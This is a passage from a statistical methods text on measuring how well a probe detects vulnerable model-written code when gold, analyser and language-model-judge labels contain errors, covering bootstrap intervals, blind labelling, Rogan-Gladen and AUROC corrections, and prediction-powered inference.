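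With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to use more prompts and fewer programs from each. At the same correlation, taking two programs from each of 100 prompts gives as much information as 133 independent programs, so an accuracy of 80% has an interval of ±6.8 percentage points. Taking ten from each of 20 prompts also gives 200 programs, but only as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±13 points.

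The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but the effect is large in real data. Yu and colleagues calculated their intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which draws 51 projects at random from the 51 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, keeps all the programs from each, and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the Source-sink method, 18.1% of attempts worked and resisted the exploit, with an interval from 14.4% to 22.1%. By our arithmetic, 2,610 independent attempts would have given an interval of about 1.5 points either way, so the actual 2,610 gave only as much precision as about 380 independent ones. The same bootstrap works for a probe's accuracy or AUROC on a gold set, with the sampling weights included in every repetition.

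### Labelling blind and settling disagreements

At least two experts should label each program independently, without seeing the analysers' verdicts, the probe's score or each other's answers. Experts who know that an analyser flagged a program may look harder for a flaw or accept the alarm, and the gold labels will then share some of the analyser's errors. Text from the model that wrote the code can also influence them. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers also studied GPT-4o's critiques of its own programs, which could have affected any labels they had not yet settled.

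The experts need to see the rest of the program, even if the probe reads one function at a time, because Risse and colleagues found that a function's own code is rarely enough to label it vulnerable or not vulnerable.

Their labelling procedure is a useful model. Two security researchers read each function's patch and any public vulnerability report, chose a label and wrote a short reason for it. They discussed every disagreement and every case that only one of them could decide within 15 minutes. If neither could, the label was "No decision", which happened for at most 3% of the functions in each dataset. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* used three annotators and a majority vote. If any of the three was unsure, a senior security expert led a discussion before the vote.

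Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions, so checking 200 would take at least 100 hours at that rate. Their reviewers had patches and reports that showed them where to look. Experts checking new model-written code won't have these, so they will probably need longer or leave more cases undecided.

#### Using exploits

When reviewers disagree, one of them can try to attack the program. A successful attack shows that the flaw is real, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, as the exploit variants in A.S.E 2.0 showed. Pourleyli and colleagues used an exploit agent that confirmed 120 weaknesses but failed to trigger another 208 candidates. Those 208 could be false alarms or flaws that the agent's test set-up could not reach. The work took about 96.3 million tokens and 29 hours.

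Some code is also hard to run. Yu and colleagues started with 236 publicly recorded vulnerabilities that looked reproducible, but rejected 41 because the old code did not build and 30 because the exploit did not work. Of the 145 tasks they kept, 38 needed a second round of review, and nine of those needed a third. New model-written programs should be easier to run than old projects, but a gold set limited to programs with working exploits would still leave out some kinds of code.

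Checking some programs with exploits and others by reading alone can create another bias, which de Groot and colleagues call differential verification. In one of their examples, doctors evaluating a simple test for elbow fractures planned X-rays for patients who tested positive and telephone follow-up for those who tested negative. However, 181 patients with a negative test had X-rays anyway. Correcting the results with those X-rays gave a negative predictive value below both the published figure and the 97% that the doctors wanted. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

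A researcher would repeat this mistake by running exploits only on the programs the analysers flagged and having experts read the rest. The experts would tend to miss subtle flaws in the unflagged programs and label those programs "secure", which would make the analysers look more accurate than they are. Every program in the gold set should go through the same steps, regardless of the analysers' or the probe's output.

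#### Undecidable programs

Some programs' labels will remain undecided, and forcing these programs into one of the two classes creates errors. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) counted a judge's abstentions as security failures. In one experimental condition, 12 of the 14 abstentions came from a single task in which the program had correctly rejected an SQL injection. On two other tasks, the judge marked every security test as passed although the code had not run as the test intended.

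A separate "undecidable" label, with a reason such as "did not run" or "depends on a missing file", avoids both problems. Leaving these programs out of the calculation brings back verification bias if flagged programs are easier or harder to decide than passed ones. Reporting the range of possible accuracies is safer. If a probe is right on 144 of 180 decided programs and another 20 are undecidable, its accuracy on all 200 is between 72% and 82%. Alonzo describes a similar method from Kosinski and Barnhart, which finds every combination of sensitivity and specificity that the missing labels would allow.

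### Freezing the set

The researcher should finalise the gold labels before choosing the probe's layer or cut-off, and should make those choices on other programs, drawn from different projects or at least different prompts. Choosing the layer on the gold set would inflate the probe's measured accuracy. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe at any of them would have a true accuracy of 80%. If the 32 results on a 200-program gold set varied independently, the best would be about 86% by luck. Real layers get many of the same programs right and wrong, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

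Freezing also means not changing the labels once the probe's results are known. Rechecking only the programs where the probe's predictions differ from the expert labels would correct some real errors, but every change would turn a mismatch into a match, so the score could only rise. If the labels need another review, the reviewers should recheck a random sample without knowing the probe's predictions.

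### Errors in the gold labels

Studies usually report how often experts agree, but seldom how often they are right. The agreement rate does give a minimum for their average error rate, because whenever two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong. The two reviewers in Risse and colleagues' study agreed on 82% of functions before discussion, so their average error rate was at least 9%. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 10% of the time. The engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study agreed on 66% of programs, so their minimum is 17% (our arithmetic). Agreement gives no useful maximum, because both reviewers may miss the same flaw.

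Kappa has the same limitation, and it also depends on how common vulnerable programs are. If half of the programs are vulnerable, two independent reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time will have a kappa of 0.64, the value that Risse and colleagues report. If only 5% are vulnerable, reviewers with the same error rates will have a kappa of about 0.25. A high kappa may also cover only some of the labels. Firouzi and Ghafari's kappa of 0.94 covers only a tenth of their programs, and they do not make clear whether they calculated it before or after the reviewers discussed their disagreements. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence that the labelling is reliable.

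Adding a third reviewer helps only with errors the reviewers don't share. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all misunderstand the same kind of flaw, the majority vote will be wrong too. Human labels can fail badly in practice. Devign's creators recruited people to identify security-related commits, then labelled every function changed by those commits as vulnerable. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* found that many of the judgements about commits were wrong, and labelling every changed function added more errors.

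Errors left in the gold set affect the probe's score just as a labeller's errors do. If 5% of the gold labels in each class are wrong, independently of the probe, a probe with a true accuracy of 80% will measure about 77%. Labelling more programs does not remove this bias. With 800 labels, an interval centred on 77% would run from about 74.1% to 79.9%, which excludes the true 80%.

The effect on AUROC depends on the kind of error and on the vulnerability rate. The table shows the expected result for a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80.

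| Errors in the gold labels | 76% vulnerable | 3% vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of each class mislabelled | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10% of vulnerable programs called secure | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10% of secure programs called vulnerable | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Where vulnerabilities are rare, occasional false alarms by the experts can outnumber the real flaws, so programs labelled vulnerable are worth checking again. In a set like A.S.E 2.0, missed flaws distort the results more, so the second check should cover programs labelled secure. Missed flaws are also more likely than false alarms because, as Risse and colleagues note, experts can be certain that a vulnerability exists but not that a program has none. If the probe misses the same flaws as the experts, its measured score may be too high.

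## Correcting scores with estimated labeller error rates

A researcher who knows how often a labeller is wrong can run the formulas for measured accuracy and AUROC backwards to estimate a probe's true scores. In the running example, this turns a measured AUROC of 0.573 back into 0.80. The corrected figure is far less certain than the measured one, though, and it can be badly wrong if the error rates come from different programs or if the probe shares the labeller's mistakes. (The exploit verdict again stands in for the true label, and the figures worked out from the cross-table are our arithmetic.)

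### The true vulnerability rate

The simplest thing to correct is the share of programs that are vulnerable. The analysers flagged 52.0% of the 28,984 programs in A.S.E 2.0. They flagged 60% of the vulnerable programs and 27% of the secure ones, so if *v* is the true share of vulnerable programs,

0.520 = 0.60v + 0.27(1 − v).

With unrounded rates, this gives *v* = 75.7%, which is the share that the exploits broke. In general, with *f* for the share flagged and Se and Sp for the labeller's sensitivity and specificity,

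v = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator is Youden's J, here 0.330.

The uncorrected share is too low here, but it can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the true share of vulnerable programs at which the bias changes direction. For these analysers, it is about 40%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses, so the uncorrected share is too high. On a test set where 3% of programs are vulnerable, the analysers would flag 28%.

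### The probe's sensitivity and specificity

The researcher can also correct the probe's own error rates by applying the same formula separately to the programs that the probe classifies as vulnerable and those it classifies as secure. This works when errors are independent, because the analysers then have the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. The table shows the expected counts for the 80% probe.

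| Probe's verdict | Analysers flag | Analysers pass | Share flagged | Estimated vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | 10,914 | 8,050 | 57.6% | 17,556 |
| Secure | 4,154 | 5,866 | 41.5% | 4,389 |

An estimated 21,945 programs are vulnerable. The probe found 17,556 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. It classified 5,631 of the 7,039 secure programs as secure, so its specificity is also 80%.

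These steps combine into two formulas. Let *V* be the number of programs that the probe calls vulnerable and *V₀* the number of those that the labeller passed. Let *S* be the number that the probe calls secure and *S₁* the number of those that the labeller flagged. With *F* programs flagged out of *N*,

sensitivity = (V·Sp − V₀) / (F − N(1 − Sp))

specificity = (S·Se − S₁) / (N·Se − F).

The probe's corrected sensitivity depends only on the labeller's specificity, and its corrected specificity depends only on the labeller's sensitivity. A researcher with a good estimate of just one of the labeller's error rates can therefore still correct one of the probe's two scores.

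*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* attributes these formulas to Staquet and colleagues and found them accurate in simulations with independent errors. It also tested a pair of equations from Brenner, which did worse. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* suggests that the comparison misapplied Brenner's equations, which predict a test's apparent scores from its true ones. Applying them to apparent scores would add the distortion a second time. The results fit this explanation. In data from 261 patients with HIV, a cell test had an apparent sensitivity of 0.65, which Staquet's formula raised to 0.89 and Brenner's lowered to 0.50.

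Accuracy has a shorter correction formula, 0.5 + (measured − 0.5) / (2g − 1), where *g* is the share of labels that are correct. It is safe only if the probe, or the labeller, is equally accurate in both classes. In the earlier example, a cautious labeller flags 10 of 40 vulnerable programs and no secure ones, so *g* is 0.70. Probe B has a measured accuracy of 79%, which the short formula changes to an impossible 122%. The two longer formulas recover its true sensitivity of 40% and specificity of 95%, which give its true accuracy of 73%.

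### The probe's AUROC

For AUROC, the inverted law is

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (PPV + NPV − 1).

In the running example, this is 0.5 + 0.073 / 0.243, or 0.80. PPV and NPV must describe the test set itself, because they change with the vulnerability rate. If the researcher has only the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, the flagged share supplies the missing information:

PPV + NPV − 1 = (f + Sp − 1)(Se − f) / (J·f(1 − f)).

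### The price of the correction

Dividing by 0.243 multiplies the standard error by about four. On 1,000 programs, half of them flagged, the standard error is 0.018 for the measured AUROC and 0.074 for the corrected one, even if PPV and NPV are known exactly. Using all 28,984 programs would reduce the corrected AUROC's standard error to about 0.014, if the programs were independent.

However, PPV and NPV are not known exactly. With gold labels for 100 flagged and 100 passed programs, their standard errors are 0.033 and 0.048, so the attenuation factor has a standard error of 0.059. This uncertainty alone adds about 0.07 (0.3 / 0.243 × 0.059) to the standard error of the corrected AUROC, no matter how many unreliable labels there are. Scoring the probe directly on 200 random programs with gold labels gives a standard error of only 0.032.

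The usual plus-or-minus interval also doesn't show how lopsided the uncertainty is. The 95% interval for the attenuation factor runs from 0.128 to 0.358. The upper limit gives a corrected AUROC of 0.70, and the lower limit gives 1.07, which is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

The corrected score can also be much less precise for one class than for the other. For the 80% probe on 1,000 programs, again with the error rates known exactly, the standard error is 3 percentage points for the corrected sensitivity and 13 for the corrected specificity. The standard error for specificity is larger because the formula for the corrected specificity has a small denominator. That denominator is small because the analysers' sensitivity, 0.60, is close to the share of programs they flag, 0.52.

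Published intervals do not always include the uncertainty added by the correction. In the HIV example, the corrected sensitivity of 0.89 has a stated interval of 0.79 to 0.95, but the method used to calculate it treats 0.89 as an ordinary proportion. By our arithmetic, allowing for the correction gives a margin of about 0.20 either way, without counting uncertainty in the reference test's own error rates.

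For the vulnerability rate, Lee and colleagues use a standard formula for the squared standard error:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + v²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²,

where *n* is the number of cheap labels, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of secure and vulnerable gold programs. A random gold set of 200 from A.S.E 2.0 would have about 49 secure programs and 151 vulnerable ones. The corrected rate of 75.7% would then have an interval of about 20 points either way. The 200 gold labels on their own would estimate the same rate to within 6 points.

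When a gold set exists, the correction may not be worth making. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate has a smaller variance than an estimate from the gold labels alone, assuming unlimited labels from the error-prone labeller. Even in the most favourable case, where half of the items are positive, a labeller that is equally accurate in both classes must be right at least 85% of the time, which means a J of at least 0.71 (our arithmetic from their condition). No labeller in the earlier table of error rates had a J above 0.33 on model-written code. On historical code, the A.S.E 2.0 analysers had a J of 0.70, just below this threshold.

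The correction is more useful when the researcher cannot run the probe on the gold programs. For example, a paper may report only a score against CodeQL's labels, while another study has measured CodeQL's errors on similar code. If the researcher has the probe, prediction-powered estimates use a gold set more efficiently.

### Resampling both sets

A bootstrap can combine the two sources of uncertainty without a new formula for each score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples the gold set and the test set separately. As in the cluster bootstrap for a gold set, the unit to resample should be the prompt or the project:

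1. Draw prompts from the gold set and estimate PPV and NPV again, using the sampling weights.
2. Draw prompts from the test set in the same way and calculate the measured AUROC again.
3. Put the new values into the correction formula and store the result.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

If both sets contain programs from the same prompts, the researcher should use the same draw of prompts for both. To compare two probes, the researcher should score both on each draw and store the difference in their scores.

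Some draws will give an AUROC above 1, about one in twenty in the running example with 200 gold programs. Cutting those values to 1 without saying so would hide a useful warning, so their share should appear next to the interval. If the resampled attenuation factor sometimes falls to zero or below, the gold set is too small to support a correction.

### Tests on language-model judges

Most recent experiments on these corrections use language models as the labellers and usually estimate the share of correct answers or a model's win rate. They test the Rogan-Gladen formula more than the AUROC law, but both formulas divide by a measure of label quality, so they have the same main weakness.

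Lee and colleagues first simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 gold items. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 rates. Lee and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the gold set, the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits.

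The method can therefore give valid intervals, but they may be too wide to be useful. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also used Chatbot Arena votes, with only 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models. Their 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Better estimators gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide from the same labels. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, similar to that of the better security labellers, so Rogan-Gladen intervals from a small gold set would probably be equally wide for those labellers. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with large samples, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger variance than the basic prediction-powered one unless the judge is perfect. Their proof assumes that the gold items are a random sample of the same population.

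A researcher can reduce the variance by limiting the error rates to plausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's two error rates together by choosing the values that make the observed labels most likely. They restrict each error rate to a 75% credible interval from the gold set. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more gold labels would achieve (our arithmetic). Estimating the error rates separately for the judge's high-confidence and low-confidence judgements lowered it by up to about 30%.

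The limits help only if they are about right. Shen and colleagues show that fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that more data does not remove. Most of this bias comes from a wrong sensitivity when positives are common, and from a wrong specificity when they are rare. The Rogan-Gladen formula behaves in the same way. In A.S.E 2.0, an error of 0.05 in the analysers' specificity moves the estimated vulnerability rate by about 4 percentage points, while the same error in their sensitivity moves it by about 10 points or more. On a test set that is 3% vulnerable, the same error in specificity moves the estimate by about 15 points, five times the true rate.

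### Borrowed error rates

A researcher without a gold set may take error rates from another study. The usual justification is that sensitivity and specificity, unlike PPV and NPV, need not change when vulnerable programs become more or less common. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the test items were positive, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased as the positive share of the gold set varied from 25% to 75%. However, they assumed that the judge's error rates were the same in the test and gold sets.

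The analysers in A.S.E 2.0 violate that assumption even though the tools, queries and tasks stay the same. Their sensitivity and specificity were 0.83 and 0.87 on the historical code. Applying those rates to the generated programs would give an estimated vulnerability rate of 56% instead of the true 76%, and a corrected AUROC for the probe of 0.61 instead of 0.80. Both incorrect values are plausible, so a researcher couldn't detect the mistake from the results alone.

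A different mix of flaws can cause the same problem. Suppose an analyser flags 90% of injections, 10% of missing permission checks and 10% of secure programs. On a gold set with equal numbers of the two flaws, its sensitivity is 50%. On a test set where half of the programs are vulnerable and 80% of the flaws are injections, its sensitivity is 74% and it flags 42% of the programs. With the gold set's sensitivity of 50%, the formula gives a vulnerability rate of 80%, although the true rate is 50%.

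Yu and colleagues built their benchmark from 65 memory-safety tasks, 42 injection tasks, 25 access-control tasks and 13 others. The overall sensitivity of 0.60 is an average over that mix, so it would be a poor estimate of sensitivity on a set of Python web applications, where memory-safety flaws are rare. The checking method can also affect which weaknesses are counted. *The Illusion of Safety (2026)*, which tested model-written C++, notes that static, dynamic and formal checks often flag different types of vulnerability.

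Borrowed error rates are especially risky for comparing code from two models. Fiedler had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead.

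Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between them, before using the same error rates for both. This check can still miss a problem. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The same risk applies when claiming that a probe works better on one model's code than on another's. The risk is smaller when comparing two probes on the same programs and labels, because both corrections use the same attenuation factor.

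The error rates must also use the same unit as the score. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how many recurring types of defect an automated judge found in a food-ordering chatbot. They warn that this is not the judge's sensitivity on single conversation turns, which the Rogan-Gladen formula would need. Similarly, the share of vulnerable *files* that an analyser flags cannot be used to correct results for a probe that scores single *functions*.

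### Impossible results and weak labels

The correction sometimes fails visibly by giving an impossible rate. Firouzi and Ghafari's study found that CodeQL had a sensitivity of 0.34 and a specificity of 0.89. Applying these figures to the 52.0% flagged in A.S.E 2.0 gives a vulnerability rate of 178%. The flagged share must lie between the labeller's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.34 cannot be right for these programs.

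Sampling error alone can also produce an impossible value. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, the formulas sometimes gave results outside 0 to 1 when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. With 500 programs, 3% of them vulnerable, the estimated vulnerability rate would be negative about 31% of the time, even if the analysers' error rates were known exactly.

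Any correction is useless when J is near zero. Semgrep and Bandit had a J of about 0.02 on DeepSeek's SecEvalPlus programs, so a change of one percentage point in the share flagged would move the estimated vulnerability rate by about 50 percentage points. On BaxBench, their J was slightly negative. If a labeller flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues describe 100 conversations in which the automated check reported no failures while human review found 23 distinct defects.

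### Shared errors

The AUROC correction always raises a better-than-chance score, because the attenuation factor is at most 1. If shared errors have already pushed the measured score above the true one, the correction moves it further from the true score.

The 80% probe that repeats as many of the analysers' errors as it can has a measured AUROC of 0.826 and a true one of 0.80. The formula changes the measured value to 1.84, which is clearly wrong because an AUROC can't exceed 1. When the probe shares fewer of the analysers' errors, the corrected value can be wrong but still plausible. If the errors were independent, the analysers would make the same mistake on 37% of the programs that the probe gets wrong. If that share rose to 46%, the measured AUROC would rise from 0.573 to 0.611 and the corrected one from 0.80 to 0.96, while the true one stayed at 0.80.

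Better labels reduce the size of this error but make it harder to notice. Suppose half of the programs are vulnerable and the labels are right 95% of the time in each class. A probe that is right 80% of the time and repeats every labelling mistake has a measured AUROC of 0.85. The correction raises it to 0.89, further from the true value of 0.80. The check for shared errors on expert-confirmed programs should therefore come before any correction.

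### Reporting a range without a gold set

When there is no gold set, a researcher can calculate the corrected score for every plausible pair of error rates and report the range. Zhang and colleagues do this for a judge that flags 10% of items. If its sensitivity is between 0.18 and 0.22 and its specificity is between 0.95 and 1, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. They call the result illustrative because they did not measure the specificity.

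For a probe, the inputs are the share flagged and the measured AUROC. The table uses the values from the running example, 52.0% and 0.573. Each cell gives the implied vulnerability rate, followed by the corrected AUROC.

| Labeller's sensitivity | Specificity 0.60 | Specificity 0.73 | Specificity 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 80%, 1.26 | 89%, 1.18 | 92%, 1.15 |
| 0.60 | 60%, 0.88 | 76%, 0.80 | 82%, 0.78 |
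| 0.70 | 40%, 0.75 | 58%, 0.67 | 67%, 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 30%, 0.72 | 47%, 0.64 | 57%, 0.61 |

If the errors are independent, the first row is impossible, which rules out a sensitivity of 0.55. The remaining values run from 0.61 to 0.88, too wide a range to show whether the probe is good. Reporting this range is still more honest than reporting either 0.573 or a single corrected figure. Sampling error widens the range further.

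Outside information about the vulnerability rate can narrow the range. If testing exploits against 50 random programs puts the rate between 64% and 88%, only three cells of the table remain possible, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.80. The researcher should take the error rates from studies of the same labeller on similar code, and fix them before calculating any corrected score, because a small change in the assumed sensitivity can make a mediocre probe look good. The table also assumes independent errors. For a probe trained on the same analysers' labels, the true AUROC could be lower than every value in the table, including the measured 0.573.

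## Combining the gold set with many cheap labels

A researcher with 200 expert labels and 28,984 static-analysis verdicts can use both. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the probe's score on the gold set and uses the cheap labels to reduce its sampling error. Unlike error-rate correction, it stays valid when the probe shares the labeller's mistakes. The gain depends on the quality of the cheap labels. In the running example, the analysers' verdicts cut the variance by only about 5%, while a labeller that is right 95.7% of the time would make 200 gold labels as informative as about 850. (The exploit verdict again stands in for the true label, and the figures for the probes are our arithmetic.)

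### The estimate for accuracy

Suppose experts label a random 200 of the 28,984 programs, and the 80% probe is right on 156 of them, or 78.0%. It matches the analysers' labels on 110 of the same 200, or 55.0%, and on 57.9% of the whole set. PPI combines these figures in three steps:

1. Score the probe against the cheap labels on all the programs, which gives 57.9%.
2. On the gold set, subtract the gold score from the cheap score. The result is 55.0 − 78.0 = −23.0 points, so the cheap labels make the probe look 23 points worse than it is.
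3. Subtract this error from the score in step 1, which gives 57.9 + 23.0 = 80.9%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, also calculated intervals from the uncorrected predictions. Those intervals missed the true value in every application.

The same sum can be written as 78.0 + (57.9 − 55.0), the gold score plus an adjustment for an unlucky sample. The probe matched the analysers slightly less often on the gold set than on the full set, which suggests that the gold programs were slightly harder than average. Over many random gold sets, the adjustment averages zero, however bad the analysers' labels are and whether or not errors are independent.

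A probe that copies all the analysers' verdicts scores 100% against the cheap labels on both the gold set and the full set. The adjustment is therefore zero, and the estimate is the probe's score against the gold labels, about 63%. The short error-rate formula would give an accuracy of 240%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs a gold set drawn at random with known probabilities, and the gold labels must be correct. If the experts make mistakes, good cheap labels only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

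### Choosing the weight

When the cheap labels are poor, the adjustment adds more noise than it removes. In the running example, the three steps give a 95% interval of about 7.8 points either way, compared with 5.5 from the gold labels alone. Half of the gold set, used without the analysers, would give an equally narrow interval. In general, the adjustment adds noise when the variance of the cheap result is more than twice its covariance with the gold result (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

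Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem by giving the adjustment a weight λ:

estimate = gold score + λ × (cheap score on all programs − cheap score on the gold set).

A weight of 0 ignores the cheap labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Let *Y* be 1 if the probe is right about a program by its gold label and 0 if not, and let *F* be the same for its cheap label. The weight that minimises the variance is

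λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F),

which the researcher estimates from the gold set. (Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the first cheap score only on programs outside the gold set, which makes their weight slightly smaller but leads to the same precision.) In the running example λ is 0.17, so the estimate becomes 78.0 + 0.17 × 2.9, or 78.5%.

When the cheap set is much larger than the gold set, the variance follows a simple rule:

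variance = gold-only variance × (1 − r²),

where *r* is the correlation between *Y* and *F*. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, point out that r² is also the share of gold labels that the cheap ones save at the same precision.

For the 80% probe, *Y* has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With the analysers' labels, *F* has a variance of 0.579 × 0.421 = 0.244. If errors are independent, the covariance is 0.16 × (2*g* − 1), where *g* is the share of labels that are correct. When *g* is 0.632, the covariance is 0.042, so r² is 0.042² / (0.16 × 0.244), or about 0.05. Using all 28,984 analyser labels therefore narrows the interval only from 5.5 points to 5.4.

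Now suppose the cheap labels are right 95.7% of the time in each class. This is how often the exploit verdicts in A.S.E 2.0 agreed with the manual audit. The covariance rises to 0.146 and the variance of *F* falls to 0.175, so r² is about 0.76. The interval shrinks to ±2.7 points. Together with the cheap labels, the 200 gold labels are as informative as about 850 gold labels alone, or about 830 if there are only 28,984 cheap labels.

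The table extends the calculation to other labellers, for the 80% probe with independent errors and unlimited cheap labels.

| Cheap labels correct | r² | Best weight | 200 gold labels are worth, tuned | Worth with a weight of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63.2% (static analysers) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 210 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 0.27 | 220 | 120 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.44 | 270 | 170 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 430 | 330 |
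| 95.7% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 850 | 760 |

A labeller must be correct about 89% of the time to halve the number of gold labels needed. In Lunghi and colleagues' study, the gpt-5.1 judge matched the engineers on 85% of the programs where the engineers agreed with each other. At that accuracy, 200 gold labels combined with the judge's labels would give an estimate about as precise as 320 gold labels alone, but the judge is probably less accurate on harder programs.

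The rule can also show how many gold labels to collect. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within 4 points takes about 384 gold labels if they are used alone, 367 if they are combined with the analysers' labels, and 90 if they are combined with the 95.7% labeller's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package, pppower, for these calculations.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the tuned method on real data. One test estimated the share of spiral galaxies among 1.36 million images, using a very accurate classifier. Tuned and untuned PPI performed almost identically there, and both were far more precise than the gold labels alone. On 1,596 satellite observations of deforestation, untuned PPI became worse than the gold labels alone once most of the observations had gold labels. Tuned PPI was better than either.

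#### Negative weights

The best weight, λ, can be negative. Take the 80% probe that repeats as many of the analysers' errors as it can. Whenever this probe is wrong, the analysers make the same mistake, so the cheap label counts it as right. *Y* and *F* are then negatively correlated, λ is about −0.24, and r² is again about 0.05. Gao and colleagues note that a negatively correlated metric can still reduce the number of gold labels needed. Some software keeps λ between 0 and 1, which would set it to zero here. The estimate would still be valid but would lose the small gain from the cheap labels.

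### Using the probe's own verdicts

A single weight leaves out useful information that requires no extra labelling. Since 76% of the programs in the running example are vulnerable, the 80% probe is right on 93% of the programs it calls vulnerable but only 56% of those it calls secure. A researcher can use the gold set to calculate the probe's accuracy in each of these two groups, then average the results in proportion to the groups' sizes in the full set. This lowers the variance by 19% without any cheap labels. Splitting each group again by the analysers' verdict raises the reduction to 25%, so 200 gold labels give the precision of about 270.

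The gain is consistent with a general result in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026). The best adjustment uses the expected result for each program given everything known about it. Chen and colleagues show that the single weight is already optimal for a yes-or-no outcome when the only other information is one yes-or-no label. A probe's accuracy involves both the probe's verdict and the cheap label, so grouping by both can do better than the single weight. Grouping helps less when the labels are good, and for the 95.7% labeller it raises r² from 0.76 to 0.79.

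If a researcher trains a more elaborate predictor on the gold set, the confidence intervals can cover the true value less often than they should. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this with 200 gold labels. When the simulation used the same labels to fit and correct the predictor, 95% confidence intervals covered the true value only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting, in which each label corrects only predictions from a model that did not train on it, raised coverage to 94.0%. A similar risk arises when a researcher rewrites a language-model judge's prompt until it agrees with the gold set, because the judge will then look more accurate on those programs than it is on the rest.

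### Extending the estimate to AUROC

AUROC is an average over pairs of programs, which makes it a U-statistic, as *powerROC* (2025) explains. Each program appears in many pairs, so the variance formula for accuracy can't be applied directly. Zou and colleagues solve this by calculating how much each program contributes to the AUROC. For a vulnerable program, the contribution is the share of secure programs it outscores minus the AUROC, all divided by the share of programs that are vulnerable. For a secure program, it is the share of vulnerable programs that outscore it minus the AUROC, all divided by the share of programs that are secure.

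The estimate then has the same form as before:

AUROC = gold AUROC + λ × (cheap AUROC on all programs − cheap AUROC on the gold set).

The weight is the covariance between the programs' contributions under the gold and cheap labels, divided by the variance of the contributions under the cheap labels. The variance rule also holds, with *r* as the correlation between the two sets of contributions. If the 80% probe gives only two scores, its AUROC is 0.80, and r² is about 0.06 with the analysers' labels and 0.66 with the 95.7% labeller. With the 95.7% labeller, combining 200 gold labels with the cheap ones gives about the same precision as 600 gold labels alone, a smaller gain than for accuracy.

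Zou and colleagues tried the method on Portuguese wine data, measuring how well density separates red wines from white. They treated the true colour as known for about 20% of the lower-quality wines and 30% of the better ones, and predicted the colour of the rest from chemical measurements.

| Labels used | AUROC | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known colours only | 0.790 | 0.0153 |
| Known colours and predictions (PPI) | 0.772 | 0.0082 |
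| True colours of all the wines | 0.775 | 0.0069 |

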